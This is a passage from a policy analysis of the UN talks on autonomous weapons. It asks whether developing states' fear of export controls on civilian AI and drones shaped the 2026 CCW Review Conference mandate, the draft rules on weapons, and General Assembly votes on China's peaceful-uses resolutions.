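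India's argument is weak where it moves from the neutrality of technology to its free supply. A centrifuge is neutral in the same sense, and India itself now licenses exports of neutral machine tools and chemicals as a member of the missile and chemical supplier groups. Suppliers usually justify controls by arguing that they cannot know how a buyer will use a dual-use item, rarely that the item itself is bad. India's paper also asks states to deal with "unaccounted proliferation" and misuse by terrorists, which seems difficult without some check on who receives the technology, but the paper leaves those measures voluntary.

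Much of the paper concerns weapons, and its proposals would keep the rules on them narrow. India wants any framework to cover only lethal systems designed for use against humans. The framework would exclude all uncrewed vehicles, as well as weapons already in service in which a human takes part in the decision to fire ("in the loop") or supervises and can step in ("on the loop"). India supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, but that law already forbids such use, so the ban would add little. An agreement on these lines would have little effect on an armed drone programme.

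UNA-UK, a British charity that campaigns on the United Nations, counts India among the states developing autonomous weapons. It also names India, with Britain, the United States and Russia, in the small group that used the consensus rule to block progress towards regulation at the GGE's last meeting of 2021. India's statements plausibly serve both its interest in civilian access, given its history with supercomputers and rocket engines, and its interest in its own weapons. The warning about stigma has also come from outside the Global South. The United States had urged states in a 2018 working paper not to stigmatise or ban the emerging technologies.

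In a 2018 position paper, China argued that states should discuss the new technologies fully before reaching any conclusion that might impede the development of AI. In the same month it announced support for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. China defined such weapons narrowly in its paper, as ones that nobody could stop once they had started and that would learn by themselves and expand their abilities beyond what humans expected. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China can support a ban, side with developing states on civilian access, and still build nearly everything it plans to build.

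### Cuba, Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement

Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See were the first five to call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, all by May 2014. Cuba blames the American embargo for shortages of vaccine equipment, and few governments have a more detailed complaint about technology denial. Its early support for a ban suggests that fear of denial doesn't always make states wary of weapons rules. At a GGE session in April 2018, which 82 countries attended, Stop Killer Robots recorded Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Egypt and Pakistan repeating their support for a ban.

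Egypt, like Cuba, rejects the extra conditions that nuclear suppliers attach to their exports and wants autonomous weapons banned, a position Egypt has held for more than a decade.

Pakistan has its own grievance over nuclear trade, because suppliers still exclude it but allow India to take part. In Geneva, though, it has mostly argued from security. It has said that a state which can attack without risking its soldiers will attack more readily, and that autonomous weapons would widen the gap between strong and weak armies. Its most obvious concern is India. In 2023 Pakistan proposed a legal instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

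The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mostly developing states that began in the Cold War, took the same side. In a 2018 working paper that Venezuela submitted on its behalf, it called for a legally binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. India, a founder of the movement, departs from the bloc's position by opposing a treaty. The movement also regularly protests against export controls that hinder development, and evidently does not see the two demands as contradictory.

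Developing states can oppose supplier controls and support a treaty against autonomous weapons without contradicting themselves. They object to a supplier deciding alone what they may buy, whereas they would help write a treaty, and it would bind the suppliers too. A treaty might even suit a state with no advanced weapons industry, since it would restrict its rivals and require it to give up little.

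### The states that want a treaty

Latin American states have led the demand for binding law. In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted a conference at which more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiations on a treaty with prohibitions and regulations. The Caribbean Community adopted its own declaration in Trinidad and Tobago that September. In December the Philippines hosted Indo-Pacific governments in Manila to discuss the subject, and in April 2024 Sierra Leone hosted West African states, which issued the Freetown Communiqué in support of a treaty.

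The regional meetings also let states outside the CCW take a position. Several Caribbean countries are not parties to the convention, and a small foreign ministry may have no one to spare for two weeks of technical talks in Geneva.

Governments in these regions expect to have the weapons used against them more often than they expect to make them. The 2019 chair's summary records some of the dangers that concern them, such as a lower threshold for using force, the spread of the weapons to armed groups, and biased training data that could lead to racial and gender bias in targeting. Biased data is a particular worry for countries whose people appear in it less often.

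Brazil, for example, holds this view while also caring a great deal about access to AI. It pressed for a treaty in Geneva in the same month that the United States began to require licences for its advanced chips. Brazil has a substantial AI market and an arms industry, and could lose from a badly written treaty, so it has tried to write the text.

### How many states back negotiations

Campaign groups count supporters at each stage, and since the counts answer different questions one cannot simply line them up.

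UNA-UK counted 66 countries explicitly calling for a binding instrument by December 2021, with New Zealand newly added. The GGE's 2023 mandate was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and did not specify whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch chair produced the rolling text from 2024 onwards to fulfil that mandate. In September 2025 Brazil gave a joint statement for 42 countries, which described the text as unfinished but a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

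A year later, in early September, the 42 had grown to 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Seventy is more than the 65 that Article 8 requires. But a state that says it is ready to negotiate has not agreed to force a conference on Russia and the United States, and some of the 70 might have hesitated to do so.

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the largest count, taken midway through the review conference. Some of the 98 were only open to negotiating such an instrument, so the rise from 76 overstates the number of new supporters. Reuters, in The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), reported around 100 countries in favour. If nearly all of the 98 were parties to the convention, they made up about three quarters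 of its 128 members.

These totals include European governments, so none of them measures opinion in the Global South. They do rule out the claim, sometimes made by critics of regulation, that rich countries are pressing a treaty on a reluctant developing world. Three of the seven states that led the push in November were Latin American, and the governments that held out were mainly those with advanced weapons.

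### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE ended three years of work on 4 September 2026 by adopting its final report by consensus, according to a UN transcript of the chair's remarks to a preparatory committee later that month. Campaigners were unimpressed by the result. The Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was to decide whether to start negotiations.

Developing states had good opportunities to shape the mandate. The parties had reserved the presidency for a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, but Reaching Critical Will reported that willing candidates were hard to find, and a Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, eventually presided. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru was to chair the committee that would write the mandate. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) describes two competing plans. The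 seven countries leading the push for a treaty wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Schialer's draft of 23 October allowed 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028.

Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter on arms talks and favours a treaty, followed the mandate through the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority nevertheless backed Schialer's plan, and a dozen states supported the quicker one. By Thursday evening every operative part of the mandate was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. One suggested replacement for "negotiate" was "consider and formulate", the wording of the 2023 mandate, which would have had the experts repeat the work they had just finished.

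On Friday a proposal appeared for a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law, and few delegates seemed to know what the term meant. The pro-treaty states then made concessions through the night. At about two in the morning the text still provided for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but it no longer specified whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by half past three the text contained neither. The conference ended shortly before five on Saturday morning with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years.

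Thöni defended the outcome in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", and that the work ahead should establish which weapons the law of war forbids and which it allows under regulation. The change has some substance, because the parties have for the first time told the experts to produce an instrument, while the old mandate asked only for its elements. But Russia or the United States can still stop the instrument from becoming a treaty, both before 2028 and afterwards.

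Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, and the other reports largely agree. Russia did most of the visible obstruction on the last night. The United States favoured voluntary norms and, by his account, helped to weaken the text. Reuters also names Israel among the governments opposed to binding measures.

### Did fear of denial affect the outcome?

Access to civilian technology was probably not a motive for the objectors, since it is not among the reasons given in the reports. Russia argued that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. According to Jurist, it also cited its earlier paper asking the group to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Delegates heard informally that the head of Russia's delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

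The edits to the drafts are better evidence than the speeches of whether fear of technology denial drove the bargaining. Successive drafts differed on whether states would "negotiate" or "elaborate", whether the result would be a protocol or something vaguer, and how far it would go beyond existing law. If technology denial had been the main concern, some draft would presumably have included a clause on peaceful uses or a promise not to restrict components. Løvold records no such amendment in any version shown on screen. Much of the bargaining took place in closed meetings, so a delegation may have raised access to technology without it being reported, but the text that Russia refused at two in the morning contained nothing that could have denied a developing country chips or AI models.

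India was on the list of blocking states in 2021, but the reports do not name it this time. Its position may have softened, or Russia and the United States may simply have done the blocking, leaving India no need to speak. Pakistan had told delegates on Tuesday that the conference's decision "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention".

The access argument may matter more in 2027 and 2028, when the GGE has to write provisions and any party can make its consent depend on one of them. Løvold thinks that governments serious about a treaty must now look outside the CCW, as campaigners had urged after the failure of 2021. The 1997 landmine ban was negotiated that way. If a treaty were negotiated elsewhere by majority vote, India could no longer hold up the text over its sentence on access.

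## Would autonomous weapons rules restrict civilian AI?

The December 2025 version of the chair's rolling text and the GGE's final report of 4 September 2026 show how far rules made in Geneva might reach into civilian life. Neither is binding, but the experts will probably start from the final report when they draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028.

Both deal with weapons and the people who use them. The only paragraph resembling an export control covered unlawful weapons alone, and the chair removed it the day before the group adopted its report. Restrictions on civilian technology could still follow, but only through later additions or governments acting on their own.

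### The rolling text of December 2025

The first part of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon with technological components. The combination finds, chooses and attacks its target without an operator stepping in. It still counts as an autonomous weapon if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand, or if an army uses it only to destroy objects.

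Two conditions in that description protect civilian technology. The combination must include a weapon, and the weapon and the components must be functionally integrated. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari takes functional integration to mean that a component belongs to the system only if the weapon needs it to operate. For example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not part of the weapon system, because the battery can fire without the data.

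The second part restates the general law of war. The third sets out the specific rules, starting with prohibitions. Armies may not use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, that causes unnecessary suffering or that for any other reason cannot be used lawfully. They also may not use one whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, or aim one at civilians.

The next paragraph goes beyond use. Under it, states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. They may keep or transfer a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair took this exception from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026), a report on an online meeting in January.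 Some participants called the exception a loophole, and one objected that the chair had left out that treaty's reporting and transparency duties.

Most of the remaining rules are about human control. States should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time and that it cannot significantly change its own mission through real-time learning. They must take all these rules into account when designing and developing such weapons. The fourth part adds legal reviews, realistic testing, training for operators and measures against bias in data sets. The fifth, on responsibility, obliges each state to take "all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations" by persons or on territory under its jurisdiction.

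The text has no list of controlled components and sets up no inspectors. It has no peaceful-uses clause either.

### A crop-spraying drone

A farmer's spraying drone is a good test of where these rules begin to apply. Besides a tank, a pump and nozzles, it carries a flight controller, a small circuit board that reads the motion sensors and satellite position and adjusts the motors. Its vision software finds weeds in the camera images and opens the nozzles above them. The software may also recognise people, so that the drone stops spraying when a farm worker walks into the row.

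Nothing in the December text applies to a flight controller exported on its own, or to software licensed on its own, because neither contains a weapon. The complete drone finds, selects and sprays its targets with no human taking part, and is as autonomous as many weapons. It falls outside the text's description only because it is unarmed.

If somebody replaces the tank with a grenade and a pilot releases it while watching the video, the drone is still not an autonomous weapon, because a human selects and engages the target. It becomes one when somebody retrains the software to recognise soldiers or vehicles and connects it to the release mechanism. The flight controller and software in that drone are then components of a weapon, but identical flight controllers on sale in a Nairobi shop are not.

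| December 2025 provision | Software, flight controller or unarmed drone | Drone that chooses targets and drops a grenade |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the weapon | Outside, for lack of a weapon | Inside, together with its software and flight controller |
| Bans on use | No effect | Forbid its use if, for example, it cannot tell fighters from farm workers |
| Manufacture and transfer | No effect | States may not make, buy or sell it if nobody could use it lawfully |
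| Human control | No effect | The army should limit where, when and how often it attacks, and be able to switch it off |
| Design, testing and legal review | No effect | The state should test and review it before deployment |
| Duty to prevent violations | Leaves a government free to license parts | The government must prevent and punish unlawful use |

The rules on testing and review could affect civilian firms indirectly. An army that buys its vision software from a farm technology company will need test results and information about the training data for its own legal review. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute made a similar point in a side-event note published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. The note describes procurement as the phase in which armies carry out their reviews and specify how humans and machines will interact. But the extra work falls on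 firms that choose to sell to armies, and farmers can still buy drones.

Stricter rules on weapons would not necessarily restrict civilian AI. Before the group's last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and for limiting the others to attacking objects that are military by nature. A drone that hunts soldiers would then be illegal however well it worked. Software that recognises a farm worker and shuts off a sprayer would stay legal, because the proposal restricts only what weapons may attack.

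### What the final report changed

Paragraph 25 of the final report describes the weapons differently. The weapons and components no longer have to be functionally integrated and need only be "operating together", and the combination must be "capable of" carrying out such an attack with deadly results. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told delegates that the new phrase means the same as the old one.

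Sari doubts this. Manufacturers normally design the parts a weapon needs for use in weapons, but many kinds of equipment can work with a weapon temporarily. In a military network, one sensor may find a target and another confirm it before a third unit fires, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. He argues that, read literally, the paragraph could cover equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare, simply because it may feed data to an autonomous weapon.

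The difference would matter to the owner of a crop drone in a war. If an army passed live pictures from farm drones to a missile battery that chose its own targets, the December wording would probably have left the drones outside the weapon system, because the battery could fire without them. The September wording might make them part of it while the link lasted.

The legal consequence Sari identifies is fairly modest. A state might have to review such equipment under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. That duty falls on the state acquiring the weapon and does not stop anyone from selling a drone. Even the looser wording does not cover a drone spraying a rice field in peacetime, because the drone is not operating together with any weapon.

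According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch also explained just before the group adopted the report that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its primary function or its designers' intended purpose. He said the group had considered and rejected proposals based on those criteria. A farm drone that somebody has fitted with a grenade and retrained software is therefore an autonomous weapon, even if its maker intended it only for weeds.

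A rule on weapons can sensibly cover products that could be used as weapons after a few changes, since soldiers in recent wars have often converted consumer drones. The same test would work poorly for export controls. A licensing officer who applied it would have to block nearly every drone with a camera, whereas one who judged products by their intended use could approve most farm equipment.

### The paragraph on manufacture and transfer

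The manufacture and transfer rule was still in the draft report of 7 July, as paragraph 34. In den Bosch circulated a new draft without it on 3 September, and the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of that day's meeting, records his explanation. He said that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implies a treaty, while the weaker "should" risked diluting obligations that states already have. Neither reason concerned access to civilian technology. He added that the paragraph might become part of future negotiations.

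Belgium had warned against this kind of solution in March, when it urged delegations not to delete paragraphs in a "consensus spree" (Varella, 2026, *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*). Austria regretted the loss of the paragraph on the day. It later complained to the committee preparing the Review Conference that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

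Brazil also regretted the deletion, and its reaction is better evidence about the fear of technology denial. Few developing countries have more to lose from controls on AI, and eleven weeks later the United States began to require licences for the advanced chips that Brazil buys. Yet Brazil wanted to keep the one paragraph that resembled an export control, probably because it thought the resemblance was slight. The paragraph would have applied to both suppliers and buyers, and only to weapons that no army could use lawfully. It would not have given any government the power to decide which countries may buy lawful goods.

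Armenia wanted the text to address a broader issue, the responsible transfer of military technologies with autonomous capabilities, including the risk that buyers would divert them. It also suggested future work on the subject. Its concern is understandable, since Turkish and Israeli drones did much of the damage when it lost a war to Azerbaijan in 2020.

Armenia's request covered only military technology, but a rule against diversion requires the exporter to judge the customer as well as the product. Exporters differ in whom they trust, as Brazil's place on the American chip licensing list shows. If a future instrument included such a rule and a government applied it to components, civilian buyers in countries that suppliers distrust would be affected first.

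### Peaceful uses and Türkiye's statement

The final report does not appear to contain a peaceful-uses clause. When in den Bosch presented it to the preparatory committee, he went through the agreed elements on the description of the weapons, the law of war, human control and judgement, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility, but did not mention access to civilian technology. If the report has no such clause, India joined the consensus without getting the sentence it had asked for in its 2025 paper, though it can still point to guiding principle (j).

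Shortly before the report was due for adoption, Türkiye put on record its understanding that nothing in the report affects states' ability to pursue "legitimate research, development and industrial activities" or requires anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. The chair agreed to Türkiye's request to publish the statement, but it does not bind other governments.

The statement is also a poor substitute for India's sentence, because it protects producers. Türkiye is a leading exporter of armed drones, and "industrial activities" could cover a missile factory as well as a tractor plant. A country without an AI industry gains little from another country's freedom to manufacture. If it hoped to get software or data from abroad, the passage on source code and training data would help a supplier refuse. Türkiye opposes any binding instrument, and its statement reads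 mostly as an attempt to keep the report from becoming one.

### Article 36 and the blinding laser protocol

The main reply to principle (j) came from Article 36, a British non-profit that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons and shares its name with the rule on legal reviews. In its *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), Richard Moyes distinguishes the fear of hampering technical progress from the fear of losing access to technology.

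He is impatient with the worry about progress, and unsure whether the delegations that raise it are sincere, perhaps naive, or simply creating another obstacle. He finds it implausible that governments would adopt a treaty and then discover that they had accidentally banned sensors, computers and algorithms. He argues that drafters can avoid this and that representatives of the technology industry have expressed no concern about it. The December text supports his view, since it does not apply to a sensor unconnected to a weapon.

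His precedent is the ban on blinding laser weapons, which he says has clearly had no effect on civilian technology. The wording of the 1995 protocol supports him. Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, and their transfer to anyone. Article 3 exempts blindness caused as a side effect of legitimate military uses of lasers, so armies could keep their laser rangefinders. Nothing in the protocol applies to surgical lasers or industrial laser cutters.

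Companies do need licences to export some civilian lasers, but under separate controls on general dual-use goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the supplier group for these goods, has a category for sensors and lasers. Western governments were controlling laser exports during the Cold War, before the protocol existed.

The protocol has banned transfers from the start, so it also shows that such a ban need not hurt civilian buyers. As a model for autonomous weapons, however, it has a weakness that Moyes does not discuss. Its drafters could identify the weapon by what its designers intended, and a laser built to blind people has no civilian market. The GGE rejected design purpose as a test for autonomous weapons. A converted farm drone also uses much the same parts as an ordinary one, so a transfer rule that covered more than complete weapons would affect civilian trade in a way the laser ban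 could not.

Moyes takes the fear about access more seriously. He thinks governments might classify certain technologies as dual-use and then make "possibly politicised" decisions about which countries may have them. In his view, this depends entirely on how states draft an instrument, and he grants that principle (j) could be useful guidance for the drafting. But he points out that nobody has explained the principle's term "intelligent autonomous technologies". A country that relied on the principle to claim access to a chip or a vision model would first have to show that the term covers it.

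### Where restrictions could still come in

If the rules restrict civilian AI, they will most likely do so through national law. The December text lets each state choose how to fulfil the duty to prevent violations. A government could rely on military discipline and criminal law, or it could require licences for flight controllers. In September, in den Bosch reworded several paragraphs to allow for differences in national obligations, and trimmed one so that it would not interfere in internal matters. The changes reassured governments that dislike outside instruction, but they also give a supplier state more room to interpret its duties broadly.

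A supplier state can restrict civilian AI without a treaty. China, which makes most of the world's civilian drones, announced in July 2023 that exports of certain drone engines, infrared cameras and radio equipment would need a licence, although the CCW did not require this.

Rules on transfer could also return. The November mandate to "elaborate" an instrument leaves its content open, and Austria, Brazil and Armenia all have reason to raise the subject again. If the old paragraph on transfers came back unchanged, it would not affect a company that sells crop drones. It would do little about armed versions of those drones, because the user can assemble them from ordinary parts after delivery.

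Drafters could limit a rule to complete weapons, which would do almost no harm to civilian buyers, but an armed group could easily evade it. A rule on components would be harder to evade, but most of the people it affected would be farmers, surveyors and hobbyists. Acheson reported that one delegation at the January consultation had already asked for effective oversight of autonomous weapons development and "relevant supply chains". India wants both action against proliferation and free access to components, and would have to choose how much of one to give up for the other.

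Verification would raise a similar problem. An armed drone that a pilot controls and one that attacks on its own can look identical, because they differ in their software. Inspectors would have to examine the code or watch the system work, and Türkiye's statement suggests how some governments would respond. If states did agree to inspections, these might extend to civilian firms, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants. Inspections are a burden, but they can also give buyers evidence to show doubtful suppliers that the goods are where they should be.

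Supplier groups could restrict civilian AI without any decision in Geneva. The Australia Group's list of equipment already includes sprayers for drones, if they can produce droplets finer than 50 microns at more than two litres a minute, because such a sprayer could spread a biological agent. Crop sprayers mostly produce coarser droplets, which drift less, and so fall outside the control. If the group's members thought that vision software posed a comparable danger, they could add it to the list, and principle (j), which covers only the CCW, would not prevent this.

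## How widely is the fear shared at the United Nations?

Reports of the Geneva talks seldom attribute an opinion to a country, but the UN General Assembly in New York publishes how each of its 193 members votes. Since 2021 China has put forward four resolutions there titled "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security". The votes on them roughly indicate how many governments worry about technology denial. Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a government risks little by its vote. The texts of 2021, 2022 and 2024 do not mention AI or chips. They cover peaceful technology in general and refer mainly to the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

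### What the resolutions say

In its 2021 resolution, 76/234, the Assembly noted with concern that "undue restrictions on exports to developing countries" persisted. It urged members "not to maintain any restrictions incompatible with the obligations undertaken", wording close to that of Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also held that the supplier groups should be open to every state and should restrict nothing that developing countries need for their continued sustainable development. Open membership would require the groups to admit the governments whose purchases they were set up to monitor. The 2022 resolution, 77/96, kept all of this and added a call for further dialogue.

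China rewrote the resolution for 2024, strengthening its criticism of restrictions but softening its demands. Resolution 79/80 calls the restrictions "undue and increasing" and singles out "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's term for sanctions that a state imposes without the Security Council. It also objects to attempts to impose them through the supplier groups. But it now asks those groups only to be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates", and to avoid "undue" restrictions, where earlier texts had ruled out any. For the first time, it suggests that states might draw up guiding principles.

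China has not defined "undue" in any of these texts or proposed anyone to judge whether a restriction qualifies. A supplier can therefore vote for the resolution and keep refusing licences, since hardly any government regards its own restrictions as undue.

### Who voted for them

| Resolution | Date of vote | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76/234 | 24 December 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 | 30 |
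| 77/96 | 7 December 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 | 18 |
| 79/80 | 2 December 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 | 11 |

Support grew by 27 votes between 2021 and 2024, but China may have won over fewer governments than that, because better attendance could explain most of the increase. The 2021 vote took place on Christmas Eve, and 30 members missed it. In 2024, 19 more countries took part and eight fewer abstained, which together account for all 27 added votes.

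Brazil abstained in 2021, as did India and Mexico, but it voted in favour in 2024, while the other two abstained again. This is according to the United Nations record of the 2024 vote in the First Committee, where all members consider disarmament questions before the Assembly takes its final vote. The committee voted 102 to 53, with 25 abstentions.

Of the 102 votes in favour, 93 came from developing countries, not counting China and eight former Soviet states. Another 23 developing countries abstained. Only Argentina and three Pacific island states with close ties to the United States (the Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau) voted against, along with Türkiye if it is counted as a developing country. Measured against the membership of the Group of 77, roughly two thirds of developing countries supported the complaint.

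Among Latin America's Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking states, eight voted in favour, eight abstained and Argentina voted against. In Africa nobody voted against. Only Côte d'Ivoire and Madagascar abstained, and Madagascar's delegation later said it had meant to vote in favour. Twenty of the 35 sponsors were African. Support was therefore strongest on the continent where shortages of money and electricity explain most of the lack of computing power. African governments may still have good reason to complain about controls on other goods, or to worry about what will happen once they can afford the chips.

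All five countries that came under the American chip licensing requirement in November 2026 had voted for the resolution two years earlier. Nothing suggests that their votes influenced Washington, but their governments can now cite the requirement when they complain of undue restrictions.

The committee also voted separately on the paragraph about export restrictions, keeping it by 87 votes to 53, with 22 abstentions. This vote is a better gauge of the grievance than the vote on the whole resolution, much of which simply praises cooperation. Brazil, Iran, Myanmar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates voted for the resolution but abstained on the paragraph. The vote count does not include their reasons. Singapore and the Emirates do a great deal of business with American technology companies, and may not have wanted to accuse anyone. Iran is very unlikely to have abstained because it is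 content with export controls.

India went further than any other abstainer. It voted against two paragraphs, one on export restrictions and one on dialogue and guiding principles, and abstained only on the resolution as a whole. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024*, India, the United States and Britain were the three governments that requested votes on the text or its paragraphs.

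After the 2021 resolution, the Secretary-General asked every member for its views, including examples of undue restrictions. Replying took more effort than voting, and far fewer governments did it. The United Nations report prints 32 replies, half of them from rich countries that opposed the 2024 text. Kenya's was the only one from sub-Saharan Africa. Small foreign ministries may have had nobody free to write a reply, but the request was an obvious chance for African governments to report any licences they had been refused.

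China brought the resolution back in autumn 2026. *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), the Chinese business outlet Yicai's report of a foreign ministry briefing, dates the committee vote to 31 October, Beijing time. The Assembly voted on 4 December. In *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Wan and Cao (2026) quote the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who began by citing the rapid development of AI and a widening technology gap between North and South. Guo condemned the abuse of export controls and the building of a "technology iron curtain". He described the majority as large but gave no figures, so it is unclear whether support has risen above 105. The vote came two weeks after the American chip rule took effect, and a government that voted in favour this time was much more likely to have AI in mind than one that did so in 2021.

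### The Western objection and China's answer

Australia told the United Nations in 2022 that it had voted against the resolution even though it agreed with most of the principles in it. It rejected the premise that supplier groups impose undue restrictions on developing countries. It also argued that the resolution would weaken the groups while several states were still seeking weapons of mass destruction, and would erode each government's sovereign right to regulate its own exports. It said that technology for development should be discussed in the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions.

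Australia proposed instead that the United Nations help more countries set up their own export controls. This could be useful to a country like Malaysia, because Washington worries about where chips sent there will go next, but it would do little for Cuba, where an embargo keeps suppliers away.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs answered most of these objections in its *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* (2024). The ministry accepts that states may control dual-use goods, and says necessary export controls are good for both development and security. It says the resolution does not threaten the supplier groups, because their own guidelines already promise not to impede legitimate civilian trade. It also accuses "a certain country", plainly the United States, of wanting to rebuild CoCom, the committee through which Western governments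 kept technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War.

The ministry also responds to the American figure that controls cover 1 per cent or less of world trade. It says this 1 per cent consists of the most advanced equipment, which developing countries need to catch up. This is a fair point, because a factory can stand idle for lack of one machine, and the loss can exceed the machine's value. The ministry adds that most of the refused applications were for developing countries. That may well be true, but the ministry gives no figures, and the suppliers have not published any that would settle the matter.

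By 2024 both sides accepted that governments may control dual-use exports and that peaceful trade should continue. China had also dropped its demand that every state be allowed into the supplier groups, which had been one of Australia's main worries. Yet there were 53 votes against the milder text, as there had been against the earlier ones. The new language on sanctions probably cancelled out any support the concession might have gained. The two sides still disagree about whether a supplier that refuses a sale owes an explanation to anyone but its own government. China wants the Assembly to discuss such refusals. The suppliers regard them as national security decisions, and guiding principles would give other governments a standard by which to criticise them.

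China has a weak claim to speak for buyers because it is also a large supplier with its own export controls. At least six of the resolution's other sponsors in 2024 (Belarus, Cuba, Nicaragua, Russia, Syria and Venezuela) were under American sanctions. For them, the most valuable part of the text was the paragraph on coercive measures. Some of the export restrictions they face were a response to war or repression, which have little to do with development.

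### Military AI

In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a separate resolution, 79/239, on AI in the military domain, by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies at every stage of a military AI system's life and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views.

The Assembly has 193 members, so at least 71 of them must have voted for both this resolution and China's (159 plus 105, minus 193). At least two thirds of the governments that complained about export restrictions in 2024 were therefore content for the United Nations to deal with military AI in the same session. But the military AI resolution limits no weapon, so voting for it committed a government to little more than voting for China's did. The majority on autonomous weapons is about as large. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*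 reports the result of a vote in October 2026.

Thirty governments sent the Secretary-General their views on military AI. India's ambassador Charanjeet Singh summarised the submissions at a meeting in Geneva on 15 June 2026, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. He said that all the governments accepted that the law of war applies to military AI, and nearly all raised the danger of armed groups and other non-state actors obtaining advanced systems. They disagreed about which forum should write the rules. Singh also said that concerns about unequal access deserved careful consideration. These two concerns conflict, because the usual way to keep a technology from armed groups is to check who is buying it, which can also restrict access.

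Singh asked that any future rules ensure "equitable access" to AI, so that its benefits reach developing countries, and that they avoid stigmatising the technology. His request goes further than the sentence on access in India's 2025 paper, which a supplier can satisfy by doing nothing. Equitable access would also require somebody to help countries that face no restriction but cannot afford the technology, and Singh did not say who should pay. Because his statement covers poverty as well as denial, it is weaker evidence than the paper that India fears denial in particular.

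### Sincere or tactical?

Governments have an incentive to exaggerate the fear. A state that wants to keep its autonomous weapons makes a better impression by defending civilian uses of AI, such as farming and medicine, than by defending its drones. If concern about access were mainly an excuse, the states that support China's resolutions would probably be the ones that resist a treaty on autonomous weapons. The positions of six countries with a strong interest in both subjects compare as follows.

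| Country | Peaceful-uses resolution, 2024 committee vote | Paragraph on export restrictions | Treaty on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | For (sponsor) | For | Supports, with bans and regulations |
| Cuba | For (sponsor) | For | Supports a ban |
| Brazil | For | Abstained | Among the leaders of the push |
| China | For (author) | For | Supports a ban on use, narrowly defined |
| India | Abstained | Against | Opposes |
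| Türkiye | Against | Against | Opposes |

Pakistan is the clearest counterexample to the suspicion, because it sponsored the 2024 resolution and also wants binding limits on the weapons. Cuba takes the same two positions.

A government's opinion of export controls is a poor guide to its opinion of autonomous weapons. The table might suggest that countries wanting access also tend to support a treaty, but six countries are too few to establish that, and others do not fit the pattern. Russia sponsored the 2024 resolution and then did most of the visible blocking in Geneva in 2026. Mexico and Panama led the push for a treaty alongside Brazil, but both abstained on China's text. Of the governments that hosted regional meetings in favour of a treaty, Costa Rica and the Philippines abstained on the text, while Sierra Leone and Trinidad and Tobago voted for it. Austria wants a treaty but voted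 against the text.

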